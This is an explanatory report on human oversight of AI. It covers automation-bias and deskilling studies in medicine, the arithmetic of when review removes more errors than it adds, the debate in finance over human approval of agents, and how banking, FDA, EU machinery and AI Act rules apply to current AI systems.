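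Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and were shown suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI program. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

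The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong, so the experiment can show that bad advice caused the errors, but not how often this happens in a clinic. The 30% error rate was far higher than that of programs in use, and no patient depended on the answers. A more accurate program would give readers fewer wrong suggestions, but they would also have less reason to doubt any given suggestion.

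Readers can also overlook what a program fails to mark. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

Warnings and training do not reliably protect people from AI errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI worked through six written cases with a language model. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received none. Because the physicians were assigned at random,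 the difference can be attributed to the errors. The trial can't show whether the training helped, since every participant had taken it.

People make similar mistakes with human advisers. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Adding a second human reviewer may therefore help little if that person sees the first reviewer's conclusion before forming their own.

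Overseers can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another randomised trial, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. Those with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but the physicians may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

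### Doctors who could stop the AI's dose

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors in a more realistic setting. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher, 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had invented all six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

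The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the 152 safe ones. In total they stopped about 63 unsafe doses and 44 safe ones, so about four in ten of the doses they stopped were safe. Stopping a safe dose is not always a mistake, because nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis and the doctor may have preferred another safe one.

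These doctors did much better than the mammogram readers, probably in part because the unsafe doses were extreme and there was no time pressure. Like Dratsch's team, the researchers controlled the advice, so the difference between 83% and 29% shows that the doctors responded to how unsafe the dose was. But the study did not compare patients' outcomes with and without AI, so it can't show that an AI supervised by a doctor is safer than a doctor alone.

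The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but no more often at its explanations or at the patient's chart. They seem to have recognised a strange dose without investigating the reason for it, and might miss a subtler error this way. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse argued for accepting the dose, and two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds.

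### Loss of skill

An overseer who relies on AI every day may become worse at the task itself. Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2025 from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

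A comparison of two periods can't show that the AI caused the fall, since the patients may have differed or something else may have changed at the centres.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

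| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that a loss of skill may be temporary.

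The Norwegian trial can't rule out a smaller loss. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish study's best estimate of 31%, although the two studies measured different things. The results for inexperienced doctors could also hide a loss, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period and beginners improve with practice. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all without it, would give stronger evidence.

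### When does review remove more errors than it adds?

A reviewer can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors and 9,800 correct decisions. A reviewer checks them all, catches and corrects half of the errors, and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. The review removes 100 errors and adds 98, so 198 errors remain instead of 200.

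The general formula is:

errors after review = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f]

where N is the number of decisions, e the share the system gets wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns. With the other numbers unchanged, the catch rate makes a large difference:

| Catch rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
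| 20% | 40 | 98 | 258 |
| 50% | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 80% | 160 | 98 | 138 |
| 95% | 190 | 98 | 108 |

The reviewer must catch 49% of errors to break even. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced readers resisted 46% of the wrong suggestions, though they were rating mammograms, which is a different task.

A more accurate system makes the reviewer's job harder. If the system got only 0.5% of 10,000 decisions wrong, it would make 50 errors. A reviewer who caught all 50 but also overturned 1% of the correct decisions would add about 100 new errors.

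If the reviewer in the example had the intensive care doctors' rates, stopping 83% of wrong decisions and 29% of correct ones, the review would remove 166 errors but replace 2,842 correct decisions. If more than about 6% of the replacements were wrong, the review would add more errors than it removed.

The example counts all errors equally, which can be misleading. If each missed error is a fatal overdose and each wrongly overturned decision only delays a treatment by ten minutes, the review is worthwhile even at a catch rate of 20%.

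Reviewers achieve more when they see fewer, more doubtful cases. Suppose a filter picks out 1,000 decisions containing 100 of the 200 errors. The same reviewer, with a catch rate of 50%, would remove 50 errors and introduce only 9, with a tenth of the work. This works only if the filter finds the doubtful cases, and a system's confidence may be a poor guide to which cases are doubtful, as it was when chatbots missed psychiatric emergencies.

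### The dispute in finance

Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told traders in a February 2026 speech that "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision" (Rathi 2026, *Renaissance at market speed*). At Knight Capital's rate of 1,500 trades a second, a firm would need 15,000 people to approve every trade if each approval took ten seconds.

In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also said that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions was unlikely to be realistic, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. Alexander (2026) reports that officials from the Bank and the international Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held with banks and insurers, several participants likewise wanted more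 emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the FCA, describes how people's role changes as a system does more by itself. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, calls this the autonomy spectrum:

| The person's role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings accounts with the customer's input |
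| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | Plans a switch of accounts and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Prepares a transfer |
| Observer | Acts within agreed limits | Makes approved transactions and keeps a log |

Most financial firms still use AI in the first two roles, and Mills does not expect every use to reach the last. The dispute is mainly about moving from approver to observer. Mills writes that human oversight "is not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may have too many cases, too little information or too much trust in the model. A firm therefore has to decide what reviewers should do and see, when they can intervene, and how to record and escalate disagreements.

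Human approval is still worth keeping for some decisions. A loan officer can ask about a gap in someone's income that the records don't explain, and has to answer for the decision. People also want someone to turn to when a decision is wrong. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, reports that 67% of consumers in research for a review were very concerned about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong. It adds that a firm will probably ask a person to confirm every step if it can't settle who pays for an outside agent's mistakes.

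A customer's right to contest a decision requires a record of the reasons and a person with the time and power to change the result, but it does not require anyone to approve the decision beforehand. Reviewing complaints focuses effort on decisions that are more likely to be wrong, though it misses errors that customers never learn about. A reviewer who has to approve thousands of decisions a day may be blamed for errors they had no real chance to catch.

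The two sides are closer than they may seem, because Rathi and Breeden objected to human approval of every action, not to all human review. Mills suggests more automation for routine decisions that are easy to reverse, and stronger controls for those that involve a lot of money or matter greatly to a customer. A lender could let a program correct an address on its own but require a person to approve any mortgage refusal. The lender should measure what share of the program's errors the reviewer catches and how often the reviewer overrides correct decisions, because both determine whether the approval step improves decisions.

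### What could replace approval

Limits on authority restrict what an agent can do, for example by capping its payments at £200 a day. The cap works even if nobody notices a fault, but it applies to one account at a time, so a fault affecting 10,000 customers could lose them a total of £2 million a day. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests using payment systems to monitor and restrict agents, since every payment has to pass through them. This proposal is untested. A limit also has to be connected to the orders it is meant to restrict, as Knight's losses show.

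With sampling, reviewers check some of the decisions afterwards. A random sample of 500 from the 10,000 decisions above would contain about ten errors. A reviewer who caught half would find five and might conclude that the system's error rate was 1% instead of 2%. A firm can correct for this by adding known errors to the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons. Sampling has a well-established statistical basis, but it is poor at finding rare disasters. If only one of the 10,000 decisions is a serious error, the sample has a 5% chance of including it.

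Automatic stops act faster than any reviewer. The best evidence for them comes from machinery, where engineers can calculate how often a certified stop will fail. Rathi cited a case from finance in which a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares in 2022 but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The case led to a £27.7 million fine for part of Citigroup. The blocks worked better than the warning, but a limit that rejected the whole order would have prevented the sale. Stops also can't reverse completed trades, and if set too tightly they may halt legitimate trading.

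Britain already makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a financial firm's work. This gives them a reason to pay for better tests, limits and staff, and the authority to withdraw a system. According to the law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the review expects this arrangement to hold while people act as operators, collaborators or consultants. When people only approve or observe, it may become harder to identify who was responsible for a result. The case for named managers rests more on incentives than on measured reductions in AI errors. Managers also need accurate reports from the people and programs checking the system, because responsibility alone does not help them detect errors.

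## Do the rules fit the systems now in use?

The law requires some of the tests, limits and reviews described so far, and companies choose to do the others. Most of the legal duties for banks, medical devices and machinery come from rules that predate language models and learned robot policies. Those rules work best for a product that has one stated purpose and stays the same after it goes on sale.

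| | Banks in the US | Medical devices in the US | Machinery in the EU, from 20 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | The bank decides that a model is important enough, and examiners may ask about it later | A company wants to sell software that counts as a medical device | A company wants to sell a machine. An outside body must take part if a safety function is self-learning |
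| Evidence required | No fixed standard, but more for important models | Usually, that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale | A risk assessment and proof that the machine meets the legal safety requirements |
| Updates | The bank decides when to validate again | A new submission for significant changes, unless an agreed plan covers them | A new assessment if an unplanned change adds enough risk to need new protective measures |
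| Who answers for harm | The bank | The manufacturer, and the clinician or hospital for careless use | The manufacturer, or whoever substantially modifies the machine |

### American banks

Model risk management is a bank's practice of testing, documenting and monitoring the models it relies on. From 2011, American banks followed guidance on it known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, compares the two:

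| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Almost any quantitative method | Complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, but not generative or agentic AI |
| Banks covered | No minimum size | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Validation | A review at least once a year | No fixed schedule |
| Models from outside suppliers | Evidence from the supplier, independent validation and a contingency plan | An understanding of the model and monitoring of its results, with no explicit call for a contingency plan |
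| Status | Not binding, but worded as "supervisory expectations" | Not enforceable, and ignoring it will not lead to criticism from supervisors |

Under SR 26-2, a bank decides how closely to check a model based on its purpose and how much business depends on it. A model that sets prices for $20 billion of mortgages would need thorough validation, while the bank might only monitor the results of one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice, though they may find that harder to prove than a missed annual review.

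Credit scoring and fraud detection mostly use ordinary machine learning, so they remain covered. However, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. The new definition of a model excludes software that simply follows fixed rules, so it would not cover a bank's order router that worked like Knight Capital's.

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving", and promised to request information "in the near future" on how banks use them. On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December.

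Examiners have had to deal with these systems anyway. By June, regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that mainly concerns the systems SR 26-2 excludes. The OCC calls these systems "Super Intelligence", a term that a recent executive order uses for AI in general, so the name does not imply superhuman ability.

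The OCC (2026) judges risk by what a failure could cause, how much authority the bank has handed over and how closely people supervise the system. It gives less weight to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This fits the Knight case well, since the router was a simple program with a great deal of authority.

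The framework also distinguishes approval of each action from active monitoring by someone who can intervene in practice. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that none of this is binding. A bank "may" record what an agent is allowed to do and test how to suspend it.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions and risk tiers for examiners. A bank's duties to its customers do not depend on any of these documents. American law bans discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to the reasons, whatever kind of model the lender used. The Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest relied on lending and consumer law, not on AI rules.

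Responsibility for AI agents is less settled. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that in December 2026 regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for these agents were unfair.

### British finance

Britain has no separate AI law for finance. The FCA says it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" and relies on existing rules. The main ones are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the rules that hold named senior managers accountable. Neither requires a firm to get a model approved before using it. Larger banks must also follow model risk principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises them.

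The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, would keep this structure. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* lists its seven recommendations:

- Review within three to six months which AI services should fall under financial regulation, including general chatbots that help people with money.
- Coordinate better with other authorities on risks that affect the whole financial system.
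- Monitor the move to more autonomous systems and clarify how the existing rules apply to them, including what a senior manager has to do to show reasonable care.
- Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that the regulator can evaluate models itself instead of relying on what firms and suppliers report.
- Create a framework for identifying and authorising AI agents and holding someone accountable for them.
- Use AI agents in the FCA's own supervision.
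- Develop a free public service that uses AI to help people with financial questions.

The proposed framework for agents would have the largest practical effect. Existing payment rules are based on a person approving each payment. The review proposes letting customers grant permission in advance, with limits, and withdraw it later. For example, a customer might let an agent move up to £500 a month between savings accounts, and the bank would check the agent's identity and permission each time. The review leaves open who would pay if the agent stayed within the limit but chose a bad account.

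Firms had told the FCA that they could not work out how the existing rules applied to new uses of AI, and a parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA responded on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice. The examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones (analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI*, 2026). The FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring (Wraight, *Data Quality for AI Governance*, 2026). It also warned firms about relying too heavily on AI suppliers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

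David Rundle, a financial services lawyer, argued that the examples did little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). But TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some members of the industry group had wanted non-binding examples, while others feared that any clarification would become detailed rules. An example can help a firm whose case resembles it, but it does not establish what a senior manager must do about a system nobody has used before.

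On 24 November the FCA added expectations for agentic AI. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Many of these companies are outside the FCA's normal supervision, which is one reason for the review of what it should regulate.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software only if it counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians does not count as one, provided that it does not analyse medical images and that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. This exclusion relies on clinicians to catch errors, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they always will.

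A device can reach the market in three main ways. In 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and none used generative AI. These figures come from Mesko's analysis of the list, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. 510(k) clearance was the route for 1,553 devices (96%), while 40 went through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices.

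Clearance makes sense for an X-ray reader that does the same job as an older one, but it is little evidence that either program improves patients' health. Clearance is also hard to apply to a language model that can answer almost any medical question, because no older device does the same job. Patients and doctors already use chatbots and tools such as OpenEvidence without waiting for cleared generative devices, so some of the most widely used systems have had no FDA review as devices.

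#### Plans for updates

A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would make frequent retraining impractical, so the FDA can authorise a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they might bring. The manufacturer can then make these changes without another submission.

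For example, a plan agreed with the FDA might let the maker of a mammogram-reading program retrain it on images from new scanners if the new version misses no more cancers than the old one in a fixed test set. The plan would not cover using the program on a different kind of scan.

The first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They work best when the manufacturer controls the change. A company that builds a device on someone else's foundation model may not know that the model has changed until it notices different answers.

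#### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published its ideas for regulating generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper rates risk by what the software does, in four steps from giving information to acting alone, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

| What the software does | A possible example |
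|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | Explains a laboratory result |
| Directs an action | Recommends a drug, as some of the red alerts in Kenya did |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Sets a vasopressor dose that a doctor can stop |
| Acts alone | Changes the dose with no doctor watching |

These examples are illustrative and do not come from the FDA. Explaining a result could still rank high on the second axis, because a reassuring explanation of a dangerous result might keep a patient from going to hospital.

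As evidence, the FDA suggests a competency assessment loosely modelled on the training of doctors. The device would first take standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety, called benchmarks. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists options for this second step, including records of real patients, silent running, conversations with actors playing patients, and prospective studies.

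The second stage matters because people who use a chatbot can do much worse than the chatbot does alone, as Bean and colleagues found, and a benchmark would not show this. But detecting an effect on health can take a very large study, as the Kenyan trial showed. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if manufacturers monitored their devices more closely afterwards.

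Lenz notes that the FDA has allowed this trade-off in principle but has been reluctant to make it, and that some monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Monitoring also cannot protect later patients unless someone notices the harm.

The paper does not settle which uses of generative AI count as devices, or how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would require. It leaves responsibility for the finished device with its manufacturer. Developers of foundation models could give the FDA information about their models in a confidential file, but would not have to. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's key guidance documents came several years after its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

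The Supreme Court has held that FDA premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer, but 510(k) clearance generally does not. A patient harmed by one of the 1,553 cleared devices may therefore be able to sue its manufacturer, as well as a doctor who used it carelessly.

### Machinery in the European Union

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the risks, checks the design against the legal safety requirements and declares that the machine meets them, so an industrial robot usually needs no outside approval.

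The rule is stricter for a safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent organisation, known as a notified body, must take part in the assessment even if the manufacturer has followed all the relevant standards. The manufacturer must set limits that the system cannot exceed as it learns, and ensure the machine can be corrected at any time. The machine must also keep records of the software's safety decisions for one year and of safety software versions for five years.

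The stricter rule does not apply to the robot cell with a learned sorting policy and a conventional light curtain, because the curtain, which performs the safety function, does not learn. The rule would apply if the factory replaced the curtain with cameras and a neural network that kept learning to recognise people. This distinction matches the engineering, because the cell's safety case did not depend on the sorting policy.

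The wording is less clear about a network that engineers train once and then freeze. Its behaviour no longer evolves, but it can still fail to recognise a person in unusual clothing. A manufacturer who reads the rule narrowly could conclude that such a network does not need the outside check.

A factory that substantially modifies a machine takes over the manufacturer's duties. Retraining the sorting policy would probably not count, but removing the fence and relying on software to keep people safe probably would.

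The United States has no comparable federal check before a robot goes on sale. A plant such as BMW's in Spartanburg relies mainly on voluntary standards and the employer's general duty to keep the workplace safe.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across sectors and puts its main duties on developers of systems it classes as high-risk. They must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, test accuracy and robustness, and keep monitoring the systems after sale. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

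An AI system that judges whether a person is creditworthy is high-risk. Its developer can check compliance without a notified body. A lender that uses the system must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. Fraud detection is exempt, and trade execution is not on the high-risk list, although its errors can spread through a market within minutes.

Medical AI is high-risk if the device already needs assessment by a notified body under EU medical device law, as most diagnostic software does. The notified body can check the AI and medical device requirements together. For machinery, the amendment leaves the AI requirements largely to the Machinery Regulation so that manufacturers do not face overlapping rules.

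Under the AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the developer specified the change in advance, as with the FDA's plans. This exception suits a credit model that the lender retrains every quarter by a fixed procedure, but it suits a general agent less well because the developer cannot list everything customers will ask the agent to do.

The delay gives developers and standards bodies more time to turn broad duties such as "appropriate" accuracy into tests. It also lets a lender use a credit model throughout 2026 and most of 2027 without meeting these duties, although laws on discrimination, data protection and consumer credit still apply.

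### Who pays for the harm?

The EU has also revised its product liability rules. The new directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update or from continued learning under its control.

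It is hard for an outsider to prove that a neural network is defective, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court can presume the defect, and the manufacturer has to rebut it.

These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data. A worker hit by a robot could claim, and so could a patient harmed by defective diagnostic software. The new directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it helps least in finance, where AI's harms are mostly monetary. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage has to rely on national law and on rules for lenders. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make other claims over AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

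### Sector rules, general rules or waiting

Supporters of sector rules argue that a bank owes its customers the same duties whether a person or a program makes a decision, and that existing supervisors know where the harm occurs. The FCA adds that broad principles leave firms free to adapt as technology changes. In the United States, the Consumer Bankers Association asked the government to clarify how existing guidance applies to AI and to train agency staff, in order to "alleviate ungrounded concerns" (CBA (2025)). Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools.

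Existing rules fit some of the AI systems now in use. The Earnest settlement and Knight Capital's fine were both based on laws that did not mention AI, and machinery engineers are the right people to decide how far a light curtain should be from a robot arm. But a bank, a hospital and a factory can all use the same language model, and no sector regulator is responsible for the whole model.

Supporters of general rules cite that gap, arguing that people deserve the same basic protection wherever a machine makes an important decision about them, and that developers should not escape duties because their product fits no existing category. The Mills Review favours the existing British framework but identifies shared dependence on a few AI systems as a risk that firm-by-firm supervision can miss (HSF Kramer). In September 2026, American state attorneys general asked Congress to act on AI risks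 to the financial system (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

A general law can still define its categories badly. The AI Act puts heavy duties on a credit model but not on a trading agent that could lose far more money in a day. Its duties also have to fit very different products, which is partly why the EU had to postpone them and treat machinery separately.

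The case for waiting is that detailed rules for a fast-changing technology would soon be out of date and might lock banks or manufacturers into the wrong tests. American bank regulators gave this reason for leaving generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) replies that banks still have to manage the risks without guidance. Meanwhile, courts and insurers have to deal with failures. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The percentage is large partly because there were very few such cases in 2021.

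Regulators can more easily defend waiting to set technical details than waiting to set basic duties. A required score on a medical benchmark might be obsolete within a year, but people will need to know who can shut down a payment agent, and who repays the customer if it fails, whichever model is in use. The OCC published its own framework less than seven months after SR 26-2, which weakens the argument that the technology is too new for guidance, but following the framework is voluntary. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent limits on criticising banks, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).
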